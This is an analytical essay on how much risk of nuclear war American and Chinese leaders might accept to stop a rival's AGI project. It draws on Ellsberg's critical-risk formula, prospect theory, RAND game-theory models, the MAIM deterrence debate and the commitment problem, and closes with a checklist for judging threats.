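Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome has less effect on whether they stay in office and when losing office is less dangerous. This suggests that Xi would be less willing than an American president to accept a settlement that made him look defeated.

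Fear of being overthrown would not necessarily make Xi more willing to attack. Goemans found that international conflict has little effect on whether leaders lose office by normal procedures, but a significant effect on whether their opponents force them out. If Xi attacked American data centers and the war went badly, he could be overthrown as a result.

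## Calculating how much risk of war each loss would justify

A leader's critical risk is the highest probability of war the leader would accept to stop a rival's AGI project. Even a leader who badly wants to stop the project might accept a 5 percent chance of war but refuse a 50 percent chance. Patell and Guest suggest that America's adversaries might accept some risk of nuclear war if they thought they would otherwise lose their sovereignty.

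### Where the idea comes from

The term "critical risk" comes from the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg. In a 1959 lecture, which RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), he modeled a threat as a situation where the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can punish resistance or accept it. The victim's critical risk is the highest chance of punishment at which resisting is still worthwhile.

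Ellsberg later used the idea to explain why American threats worked against the Soviet Union in 1962 but failed against North Vietnam. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), he argues that Soviet leaders could remove their missiles from Cuba without sacrificing their regime, although the retreat may have contributed to Nikita Khrushchev's fall. Many American officials wrongly thought North Vietnam's leaders also had less at stake than the United States did. Hanoi was willing to run a much higher risk than Moscow had been. Americans could similarly underestimate Beijing's stake in AGI.

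Ellsberg's earlier paper on surprise nuclear attacks, *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), defined critical risk as the chance of an American strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. A high critical risk was reassuring because Soviet leaders would then wait unless they were nearly certain of being attacked. With AGI, leaders gamble by attacking rather than by waiting, so a high critical risk is alarming because a leader would attack despite a serious danger of war.

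Snyder and Diesing (1977) applied critical risk to international crises in *Conflict among nations*. In their model, each government can stand firm or give in. A government should stand firm as long as it thinks the chance of its opponent standing firm is below its own critical risk. A government with more to lose by giving in can therefore accept more danger.

The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, comparing crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation. In such a crisis, each side's stakes matter at least as much as its conventional forces. For example, he thinks Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than the United States, China or South Korea cares about ending his family's rule.

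### The formula

Suppose a leader can either live with the rival's AGI, which has a value of C, or try to stop it. The attempt leads either to success without a war, which has a value of A, or to war, which has a value of W. If the probability of war is p, the attempt is worth, on average:

(1 − p)A + pW

The leader should make the attempt if this is greater than C. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the critical risk:

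p* = (A − C) / (A − W)

The highest chance of war a leader would accept equals the leader's stake divided by how much worse war is than success. A leader whose stake is half as large as that difference would accept up to a 50 percent chance of war. Ellsberg's 1960 formula has the same form.

The leader doesn't know C, because nobody knows exactly what the rival's AGI would do. Let b be the leader's belief, as a probability, that the feared loss would follow. If L is the value of that outcome and S is the value of living with the rival's AGI without it, then:

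C = bL + (1 − b)S

### An illustrative example

The illustrative values below describe Case B, in which the rival gains a lasting lead but nuclear deterrence still works. Here, Chinese leaders fear the end of Party rule, and American leaders fear the end of US primacy.

| Outcome | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| The project stops without a war (A) | 100 | 100 |
| The rival gets AGI, but the feared loss doesn't follow (S) | 80 | 80 |
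| The feared loss follows (L) | 5 | 50 |
| Nuclear war (W) | 0 | 0 |

Beijing's L is low because Chinese leaders could lose everything if the Party fell, while Americans who lost primacy would still govern themselves. If both leaders think the feared loss has a 10 percent chance of following, Beijing's C is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 80, or 72.5. Beijing's critical risk is therefore 27.5 percent, and the same calculation gives 23 percent for Washington. If both put the chance at 70 percent, Beijing's critical risk rises to 72.5 percent but Washington's only to 41 percent.

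The gap between the two critical risks is 45 percentage points multiplied by b, so the difference in stakes matters only when leaders strongly believe their fears. At b = 0 both would be 20 percent, because setting S at 80 assumes that a rival's AGI does some harm in any case.

These percentages are probably much too high. Giving the loss of primacy a value of 50 means that a president would be indifferent between losing it for certain and a coin toss between complete success and nuclear war, and few presidents would accept that coin toss. The example is more useful for comparing the two countries than for estimating how much risk either would take.

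### How strongly leaders believe their fears

Experts disagree widely about how much advanced AI would benefit the country that has it. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone is more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent. For a leader with an L of 5, increasing b from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the critical risk from 27.5 to 57.5 percent. That 30-point increase is nearly as large as the gap between Beijing and Washington at b = 0.7.

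Fearon's chapter is a good argument for a low b. He doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which could respond with decoys or even hide nuclear weapons inside the attacker's country. He concludes that neither a sudden AGI superweapon nor a shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify pre-emptive attacks.

This should reassure Washington more than Beijing. Fearon also expects AGI to help small groups run influence campaigns that spread distrust and weaken governments. Nuclear weapons wouldn't protect the Communist Party from such campaigns, and the Party already worries about foreign subversion.

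However, Beijing might have a lower b than Washington. A lasting American lead would bring down the Party only after several uncertain steps, while a lasting Chinese lead would damage American primacy much more directly. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If b is 0.3 for Beijing and 0.7 for Washington, the asymmetry almost disappears, with a critical risk of 42.5 percent for Beijing and 41 percent for Washington.

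### If an attack might fail

So far the formula assumes that an attack either stops the rival's project or starts a war, but an attack might do neither. Ellsberg recalls that after the Cuban missile crisis, Americans counted about a third more missiles leaving the island than their intelligence had found there, so even accurate bombing would have missed some. An attack on an AI project could similarly miss a hidden data center or a stolen copy of the model.

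Let s be the chance that an attack works, given that it doesn't start a war. If it fails, the leader has to live with the rival's AGI after all. The critical risk becomes:

p* = s(A − C) / [s(A − C) + C − W]

If s is 1, this formula is the same as the original. If s is 0.5 and b is 0.7, Beijing's critical risk falls from 72.5 to about 57 percent and Washington's falls from 41 to about 26 percent. Washington's falls by a larger proportion because Washington would lose more by going from life with a Chinese AGI to war.

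Even an unreliable attack might seem worthwhile if it is unlikely to start a war. If sabotage has only a 20 percent chance of working, the critical risks are about 35 percent for Beijing and 12 percent for Washington. A quiet cyberattack would probably carry a much lower risk of war, so on these numbers either leader might try one.

But leaders can't choose s and p separately. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models how conventional forces affect both the balance of power and the risk that a conflict becomes nuclear. An attack on a rival's AI project could involve the same trade-off, since bombing many data centers would do more damage than hacking one but would also be more likely to start a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a non-nuclear attack by either country probably couldn't do enough damage to the other's project. If that's right, any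 attack likely to work would also be very likely to start a nuclear war.

### If nuclear war is much worse than losing power

In the example, a Chinese leader considers losing power almost as bad as nuclear war. Many leaders would consider nuclear war far worse, since after losing power they could survive in exile or even in prison, and their families and country would survive too. Raising Beijing's L from 5 to 40 represents this view. With b = 0.7 and an attack that always works, Beijing's critical risk falls to 48 percent, only seven points above Washington's.

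Lowering the value of war, W, from 0 to −900 makes nuclear war 1,000 points worse than success instead of 100. The original critical risks at b = 0.7 then fall to about 7 percent for Beijing and 4 percent for Washington, which seem closer to what a real leader might consider. Beijing's is still almost 1.8 times Washington's, because the change makes war equally worse for both.

Expecting a limited war could have the opposite effect. If Beijing expected a short conventional war and valued it at 30, it would prefer war to living with an American AGI, which it values at 27.5 when b = 0.7. It would then attack even if it thought war was certain. Much of the danger may therefore come from leaders who think they can keep a war small.

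In Case C, the rival can impose its will on everyone, so Washington would lose self-government as well as primacy. Lowering Washington's L to 5 gives both countries the same critical risk, 72.5 percent at b = 0.7. A president who believed that a Chinese AGI would lead to Case C would have as much reason to risk war as a Chinese leader who feared the end of Party rule.

The table compares these versions of the example, with W at 0 throughout.

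| Assumptions | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Weak belief (b = 0.1) | 27.5% | 23% |
| Strong belief (b = 0.7) | 72.5% | 41% |
| Strong belief, and an attack works half the time | 57% | 26% |
| Strong belief, and Beijing ranks nuclear war far below losing power | 48% | 41% |
| Strong belief, and both countries fear Case C | 72.5% | 72.5% |

### Prospect theory and the fear of loss

The formula assumes that leaders care only about the average value of their options. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often choose differently. In their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they already have. A loss hurts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion. People also become less sensitive as losses grow, so losing a second 50 points hurts less than losing the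 first 50. Kahneman and Tversky modeled this by raising the size of each gain or loss to the power of 0.88.

It might seem that loss aversion would make American leaders much more willing to fight for primacy. But suppose Washington's reference point is A, a world in which China has no AGI. At b = 0.7, living with a Chinese AGI is a loss of 41 points, and war is a loss of 100. Since both are losses, loss aversion multiplies both by 2.25 and cancels out:

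p* = (2.25 × 41^0.88) / (2.25 × 100^0.88) = 0.41^0.88 ≈ 0.46

Diminishing sensitivity still raises Washington's critical risk from 41 to about 46 percent and Beijing's from 72.5 to about 75 percent, because the step from a bad loss to a terrible one feels smaller than it is.

Loss aversion does matter if a leader has come to accept the rival's AGI as normal. The leader then judges outcomes against C, so stopping the project counts as a gain and war as a loss. Washington's critical risk falls to about 24 percent and Beijing's to about 51 percent. The same leader could therefore be much more willing to attack before the rival's AGI arrives than after getting used to it.

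American leaders probably use today's position as their reference point, because their country is ahead and they have promised to keep it there. Chinese leaders' reference point is less clear. They are used to being behind in AI, so an American AGI might not seem like an entirely new loss, at least in Case A. But they also rule China and don't want to treat losing power as normal.

Beijing could also use a third reference point, the position the Party has promised China by 2049 as part of national rejuvenation. Compared with that position, even the present is a loss. If the promised position is worth 120 points, Beijing's critical risk is about 74 percent, almost the same as with A as the reference point.

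Prospect theory also holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities, which could make a leader especially cautious about a 1 percent chance of nuclear war. Kahneman and Tversky estimated the exponent from people's choices about modest, mostly hypothetical sums of money, so it is at best a rough guide to how a president or general secretary would feel about losing a city.

### RAND's equilibrium model

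In a critical risk calculation, a leader estimates the chance of war and then accepts or refuses it. But that chance depends on what the rival does, and the rival is making its own estimate. For this reason, Barry O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990) classifies early models by Ellsberg and Snyder as decision theory rather than game theory. In a game-theoretic model, the analyst looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

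In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses this approach to model the United States and China for RAND. He starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. He then adds AGI "wonder weapons," repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes the competition less stable.

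Root reaches a more hopeful result when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to other countries. These dangers could give both governments a reason to cooperate on limiting who has AGI. An earlier RAND model, from Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, has a similar result. Cooperation in that model can become stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first, according to the summary in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026).

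Tan argues that this may not work once a race is under way. If a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally whoever caused it, the harm lowers both their payoffs by the same amount and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy AGI. However, his model assumes the winner takes almost everything, which is much closer to Case C than to Case A or B.

A shared danger can also raise critical risk. Suppose both countries have dangerous AI projects, so that stopping only the rival's would leave the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. The danger then lowers A and C by the same amount, and the leader's stake stays the same. But if war would end both projects, the danger doesn't lower W, so war looks less bad by comparison. Taking 20 points from both A and C raises Washington's critical risk at b = 0.7 from 41 to about 51 percent. Fear of a shared catastrophe could therefore make an attack more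 attractive, unless that fear also led to an agreement.

Critical risk is better than an equilibrium model for comparing how much danger two leaders would accept, but it can't predict who would back down. The political scientist Robert Powell shows this in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, which models a nuclear crisis where neither side knows how determined the other is. In his model, the less determined state sometimes wins, and some states are more likely to escalate against a more determined opponent. Beijing might therefore give way first even if it has the higher critical risk.

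### What these numbers can't show

Every value in the example is an assumption. Nobody has measured how Xi Jinping or an American president would rank these outcomes, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that AGI's effects on international relations are very hard to predict. Ellsberg called his own framework, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions." The calculation can show which assumptions matter most, but its agreement with someone's intuition isn't evidence that either is right.

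The probability of war is also hard to estimate, even afterward. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We Haven't Got But One More Day*, modeled the Cuban missile crisis and found that the chance of nuclear war reached as high as 60 percent. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. Dixit and his colleagues argue that both sides lost control of the risk, so a leader who starts with a danger below his critical risk could soon face one well above it.

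Governments also don't make these calculations as a single person would. O'Neill cites work on the conditions under which a state would act as if it had one set of preferences even while domestic groups competed to set its policy, but those conditions may not hold in a crisis. Delaney's analysis of MAIM treats both countries as unified, which he thinks is fairly accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the important decisions about AI.

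Kennedy's advisers disagreed about Cuba even though they had much the same intelligence. His military chiefs wanted a large air attack, Robert McNamara argued for a blockade, and former secretary of state Dean Acheson thought only bombing would work. Even after the blockade worked, Acheson called it a hundred-to-one shot. If Xi's generals told him that an attack on American data centers would succeed and his diplomats told him it would start a nuclear war, his decision would depend largely on whom he believed.

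## Judging whether each side would believe the other's threat

If Xi decided that stopping an American AGI was worth a serious risk of war, officials in Washington would see only his warnings and preparations, not the decision itself. A leader who would never attack has good reason to issue the same warnings, since doing so is easy and might work. If Beijing could stop an American project just by saying that the Party's survival was at stake, it would probably say so whether or not it was true.

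Both governments have made threats they didn't carry out. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff. In 2012 Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line." When the Syrian army used them the next year, he accepted a deal to remove the weapons and didn't strike.

Governments usually make threats believable by doing something a bluffer wouldn't do. Moving troops to a border, for example, is expensive and makes an attack easier. This works badly for threats of sabotage. A government that proved it could disrupt a rival's AI project would help the rival fix the weakness, so it has to hide its most persuasive evidence.

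### What the target loses by stopping

Even a threat that the target believes can fail, because the target has its own reasons to continue. Let G be the value to the target of continuing without an attack, H the value of stopping, and X the value of continuing and suffering an attack. The target should stop only if it thinks the chance of an attack is greater than:

(G − H) / (G − X)

With illustrative values of 100 for G, 60 for H and 20 for X, the target should stop if it thinks an attack is more than 50 percent likely. But if an attack would do no harm beyond destroying the project, the target would lose its project either way. X and H are then about equal and the formula gives 100 percent, so the target might as well continue and hope no attack comes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael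 Mazarr, who raised this objection to MAIM, the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

To work, the threat has to put more than the project at risk. War is the obvious candidate, but it would also hurt the side making the threat, so a more frightening threat is harder to believe.

The threatener can also make stopping less painful, so that its threat doesn't need to be as believable. If Beijing offered to limit its own AI in return, H might rise from 60 to 80, and the chance of attack needed to persuade Washington would fall from 50 to 25 percent.

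The economist Thomas Schelling thought it was usually harder to compel a country to stop something it is already doing than to deter it from starting, because stopping means backing down in public. American and Chinese companies are already trying to build AGI, so most threats against their projects would be attempts to compel.

### Threats in each direction

Beijing has the stronger motive to attack in Case B, where a lasting American lead could endanger Party rule. But the United States could deter a Chinese attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. American officials who agreed would have little reason to stop developing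 AGI.

An American president would also find it hard to yield. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to call a settlement weakness and a surrender to blackmail, even one in the country's interest. They add that antiwar feeling could instead push the president toward a settlement the country shouldn't accept.

Chinese leaders have some reason to believe an American threat to attack their AGI project. In 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the Trump administration maintained that it didn't need approval from Congress, as Patell and Guest recount. Chinese leaders know that a president can order such an attack quickly. But unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

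China's leaders would also lose a great deal by stopping. They have promised their people technological strength and an end to foreign humiliation, and halting a leading AI project on American orders would break both promises. In the formula, H would be very low for Beijing. Washington probably has better means of attack than Beijing, but Beijing would resist threats more stubbornly than Washington would.

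The Cuban missile crisis shows that a nuclear power will sometimes run these risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity, but cites the crisis as a counterexample. But Soviet missiles in Cuba looked like weapons from the start, while a data center looks the same whether it is training an AGI or answering customers' questions.

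### Delaney's 25 percent

Delaney tries to quantify the MAIM argument by breaking it into three claims about an American project to build superintelligence and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability | Main reasons to believe it | Main reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one, slowly enough for China to notice | Some Chinese nuclear weapons would probably survive, and the effects of new technology are hard to predict |
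| China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Beijing wouldn't trust Washington to respect its sovereignty afterward | Beijing would fear retaliation, might expect to catch up, and would have no clear point at which to act |
| The United States backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China might accept limits too | The project might survive, Washington might suspect a bluff, and hawks might prevail |

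Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. On Delaney's figures, the other 75 percent is made up of three outcomes: a 30 percent chance that China never expects to lose its power, a 28 percent chance that it does but either doesn't attack or fails to cause much delay, and about a 17 percent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down.

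These numbers are one analyst's judgments, and small changes to them have a large effect on the result. Raising each by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. The second claim also counts only attacks that happen. If a Chinese threat persuaded Washington to stop before any attack, MAIM would have worked, but this outcome has no obvious place in the calculation.

Delaney's estimate is about superintelligence. If the American project produced only AGI, Beijing would be less likely to expect near-total defeat. Lowering the first probability to 30 percent, for example, reduces the total to about 11 percent.

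Delaney gives no figures for an American threat against a Chinese project. The first claim might be at least as likely, because many American politicians already describe a Chinese victory as a catastrophe. The third looks less likely, because Xi would have more to fear from backing down than an American president would.

### When leaders are most likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) draw on the history and theory of preventive war to argue that a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival and thinks preventing this by force would be worth the losses. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from a later version of their work. The table applies them to each country.

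| Variable | Beijing, facing an American AGI | Washington, facing a Chinese AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Largest if Beijing expects a decisive American advantage; smaller if it expects to follow soon | Large even in Case B, because the United States would lose first place |
| How well an attack would work | Doubtful, because several American companies could each carry on | Doubtful, because Washington might find the project late |
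| What an attack would cost | Possibly nuclear war | Possibly nuclear war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | More so if leaders think Washington wants to overthrow the Party | Less so if leaders think a decent peace with China is possible |

Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest if leaders believe that AGI will cause explosive economic growth and give decisive military advantages, that these changes will come quickly, and that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead. Leaders who believe all of this expect Case C, a decisive strategic advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

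An earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Both versions conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If the United States built AGI first, the greater danger might then be an American attack on China's unfinished project. A state with AGI may be more willing to attack because it knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons, while a state without it has to guess what AGI can do.

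The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial test. The United States could have attacked the Soviet nuclear program and didn't, which fits the finding that war is unlikely even when a country has a monopoly to protect. But American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb to take several more years, and a president who knew that a rival's AGI was six months away would feel more pressure to attack.

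Clark thinks the risk of war depends on whether leaders believe AGI will be enormously powerful. Government advisers who persuade leaders of AGI's power might make them take its dangers seriously, but might also make them more willing to attack.

### Whether there is a moment to strike

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr don't consider MAIM threats credible. They argue that nobody would have good enough information about a rival's AI to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. They also think the target could defeat the threat by racing to superintelligence first and using it to prevent an attack, and that neither side could do enough damage without nuclear weapons.

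They fear the threats would still be dangerous. Each government would watch the other's AI with what they call "an intensity verging on paranoia." A misunderstanding could start a war, since a frightened leader might order an attack even if it made no sense.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr takes the argument about timing further. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, over a longer period than some of its advocates predict, and unevenly across kinds of work. An AI might be superhuman at programming but much less useful in biology. Even a brilliant discovery would take years to test, manufacture and put to use. If he is right, neither Beijing nor Washington would ever reach a point where waiting one more day meant defeat.

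Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that a single dramatic threshold could change both governments' calculations. There are some signs of such a threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AI coding agents' large role in building new AI may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, and that an attack would be especially likely if leaders could see a rival's AIs undergoing one.

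Gradual change doesn't rule out preventive war. Before 1914, German generals watched Russia rearm over several years, and some wanted to fight before Russia finished, even though no single new railway or regiment forced the decision. Leaders can also attack when another crisis gives them the opportunity. Delaney thinks a Chinese attack on American AI would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

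Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a threshold, the intelligence recursion, in which AI research runs without people. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They say David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for MIRI, an American AI safety nonprofit, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "enough," and no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. If a state were unsure how a rival would react to its AI project, the rival could begin with small acts of sabotage and increase the pressure. The early acts would show that the rival was serious and leave time to negotiate.

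The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone would recognize a nationwide blackout and a rival gives up very little by not causing one. A country that stops automating AI research gives up something valuable, and it may not know how close it had come to provoking an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit.

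Small acts of sabotage can also be hard to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can deter even when nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because a country will hesitate to build something its rivals are likely to ruin. The likely financial loss may deter it, but a government that doesn't know who attacked it, or why, can't tell what concession would make the attacks stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that many of the dangers critics attribute to MAIM, including poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, would exist even if nobody had proposed it. But they concede that a threat to respond to something as vague as "AGI" would do little to shape a rival's expectations. Their defense applies to threats against a visible attempt to automate AI research, but it doesn't make a general threat against the other country's AGI believable.

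### The commitment problem

If a war over AGI would be very destructive, the two governments should prefer almost any deal to fighting. James Fearon explained in 1995 why governments might fight anyway, even if each knew exactly how strong and determined the other was. One of his explanations, now known as the commitment problem, is that a country about to become stronger can't reliably promise not to use that strength.

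In a simple example, two countries are dividing something worth 100 points. The defender, which is now the stronger military power, would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 20 points by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 50 points to the defender (70 minus 20) and 10 to its rival (30 minus 20). Any division that gives the defender between 50 and 90 points is better for both than war.

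If the rival will soon have AGI, and the defender's chance of winning will then fall to 20 percent, fighting later will be worth nothing to the defender, so the rival will be able to demand nearly everything. Today the rival would gladly promise to leave the defender 60 points, and might mean it. But once it has AGI, it will have no reason to keep the promise. A defender who foresees this may attack now for an expected 50 points, even though both countries would have preferred the deal.

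The example leaves out any reason the rival might have for keeping its word, such as protecting its reputation, and it treats war as far less destructive than it would be between two nuclear powers. If war were destructive enough, the defender would accept even a very bad peace. But the example still shows why sincere promises might not be enough, and why a leader might attack a rival who has done nothing hostile.

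Threats also depend on promises. When Beijing tells Washington to stop a project or face attack, it is also promising not to attack if Washington stops. American officials might reasonably worry that China would continue its own project in secret and then use the advantage against them. Beijing would have the same worry that the United States could promise to stop but hide a project. Unless each side can check what the other is doing, even a believable threat might not get the target to comply.

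### Promises of restraint

If leaders attack because they fear what a rival would do with AGI, the rival might prevent the attack by reducing that fear. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and they see two obstacles.

The first is the power-shift problem, which is that a promise has to hold even after AI has transformed the country that made it. A trillion-dollar penalty might restrain the United States today but seem trivial if AI had made the country many times richer.

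The second is the type-shift problem, their name for the risk that a country's intentions will change with its leaders or its power.

Patell and Guest first consider costly signals, actions expensive enough to reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives. Simply spending money to show goodwill wouldn't work, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid an attack. It would have more to gain, since it plans to exploit its advantage later. Public promises are somewhat better, since a president who broke one would damage the United States' reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, especially if the United States benefited, and other governments might no longer be strong enough to object.

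A more promising signal is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, it could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington attacked a rival. If the United States were powerful enough, it might take them back by force, but it would then have to deal with the host and the rival at once.

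The strongest measures are what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which would make an attack on another country's survival very difficult or impossible. Developers might build AI that refused to help with such an attack, or engineers might design weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. Nobody can yet make AI refuse such requests reliably. Beijing would also have to confirm that the safeguards were still in place and that the United States had no secret AI without them. AI could also help with research that looked harmless but led to a weapon that needed no further help from AI.

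Patell and Guest think Chinese leaders will be far from certain that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, so these measures could help without convincing them completely. Suppose Xi sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Party. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 12.5 percent. If American assurances reduced the last figure to 25 percent, the danger would fall to about 6 percent, and the risk of war he was willing to accept would fall too.

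Hendrycks and Khoja think states can't trust such assurances at all. Russia, they say, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They may be right about Russia, but a promise could still lower fear without removing it. Assurances can also backfire. If Washington suddenly announced strict rules for new AI weapons, Beijing might conclude that the United States was close to having some.

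American companies complicate any promise by the American government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Beijing may therefore doubt any claim that a company's AGI is outside Washington's control. It may also doubt that Washington can make the company keep a promise.

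Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States prepare to withstand an attack if the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI projects harder to disrupt. This would make Chinese threats less credible, but it could also increase Beijing's fear of an American AGI that it couldn't stop. Protection is therefore more reassuring if the United States also offers to limit or share some of the benefits.

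### Promising to respect Party rule or American primacy

Washington could in principle promise to leave Communist Party rule alone without giving up its lead, because the United States can have the world's best AI, largest economy and strongest military while the Party governs China. The two countries have lived with something like this arrangement for decades. The Department of War has already said that it doesn't seek regime change, and Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide how American AI behaves.

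Beijing can't make a similar promise about American primacy. Primacy is relative, so the United States could lose it just because China became richer and stronger. Even a sincere promise never to attack Americans or interfere in their elections wouldn't prevent that. China would have to hold back its own growth or let the United States stay ahead in AI, which would mean abandoning national rejuvenation.

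Beijing could promise to respect parts of American primacy by agreeing not to attack US allies, close sea lanes or use its AI exports to coerce other countries. These promises would matter to Americans who value primacy for the safety and trade it protects, but they would do little to satisfy a president who had promised that America would always be first.

The American promise is easier to state, but Beijing would find it hard to check. Chinese officials describe foreign news, human rights groups and online criticism as tools of subversion. Washington can promise not to invade China or run covert operations against the Party, but it can't promise that Americans will stop criticizing the Party. If an American AI gave Chinese users honest answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, Beijing might say Washington had broken its promise, even though Washington would consider the answers free speech.

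In Case C, each country would need a promise that the other, if it won, wouldn't overthrow its government. Neither could guarantee this more easily than the other, because the winner could break its word with little fear of punishment. American assurances are more useful in Case B, where Washington would have a reason to keep its promise because China could still retaliate. There they might reduce the fear that gives Beijing its strongest reason to attack. Chinese assurances could do less to reduce the American fear of losing first place, but a threat of nuclear war over first place is also less believable.

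### A checklist for judging a threat

These questions apply whether Beijing or Washington makes the threat:

1. **What does the threatener want the other side to stop?** "Don't automate AI research" is clearer than "don't build AGI."
2. **What would its leaders lose if the project succeeded?** Fear of Case C makes an attack more plausible than fear of Case A or B.
3. **Do they believe the loss is likely?** What they give up to avoid it is better evidence than what they say.
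4. **Could an attack cause a delay that matters?** A few weeks would rarely be worth the risk.
5. **How might the target retaliate?** The threatener needs a reason to think it could endure the response.
6. **What would the target lose by stopping?** An offer of equal limits makes it easier to comply.
7. **Would the target be safe if it complied?** It needs some way to check that the threatener has stopped too.
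8. **Has the threatener done anything that a bluffer wouldn't?** Examples include moving forces, accepting economic losses and sharing information that it would prefer to keep secret.

A threat can seem weak on several of these questions and still lead to war, because the side making it may answer them differently. Analysts should write down what they expect to see if they are right. American officials who think Beijing is bluffing shouldn't expect it to prepare its economy for a sudden break with the United States, while those who think it is serious should expect it to accept some losses before it attacks. If these predictions fail, the judgment behind them is probably wrong.

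Another bad sign is an explanation that would fit anything the rival did. An official who treats China's silence as proof of secret preparations and its warnings as proof of hostile intent has stopped learning from the evidence, and so has one who dismisses every warning as propaganda. It is also suspicious if the officials who most want to continue a project are the most certain that the rival will never attack it.

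The United States misjudged a Chinese threat during the Korean War. In October 1950 Premier Zhou Enlai told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. Many American officials dismissed the warning as a bluff, partly because they distrusted the ambassador, even though China had already moved large forces to the border. Chinese troops entered Korea about two weeks after Zhou's warning.
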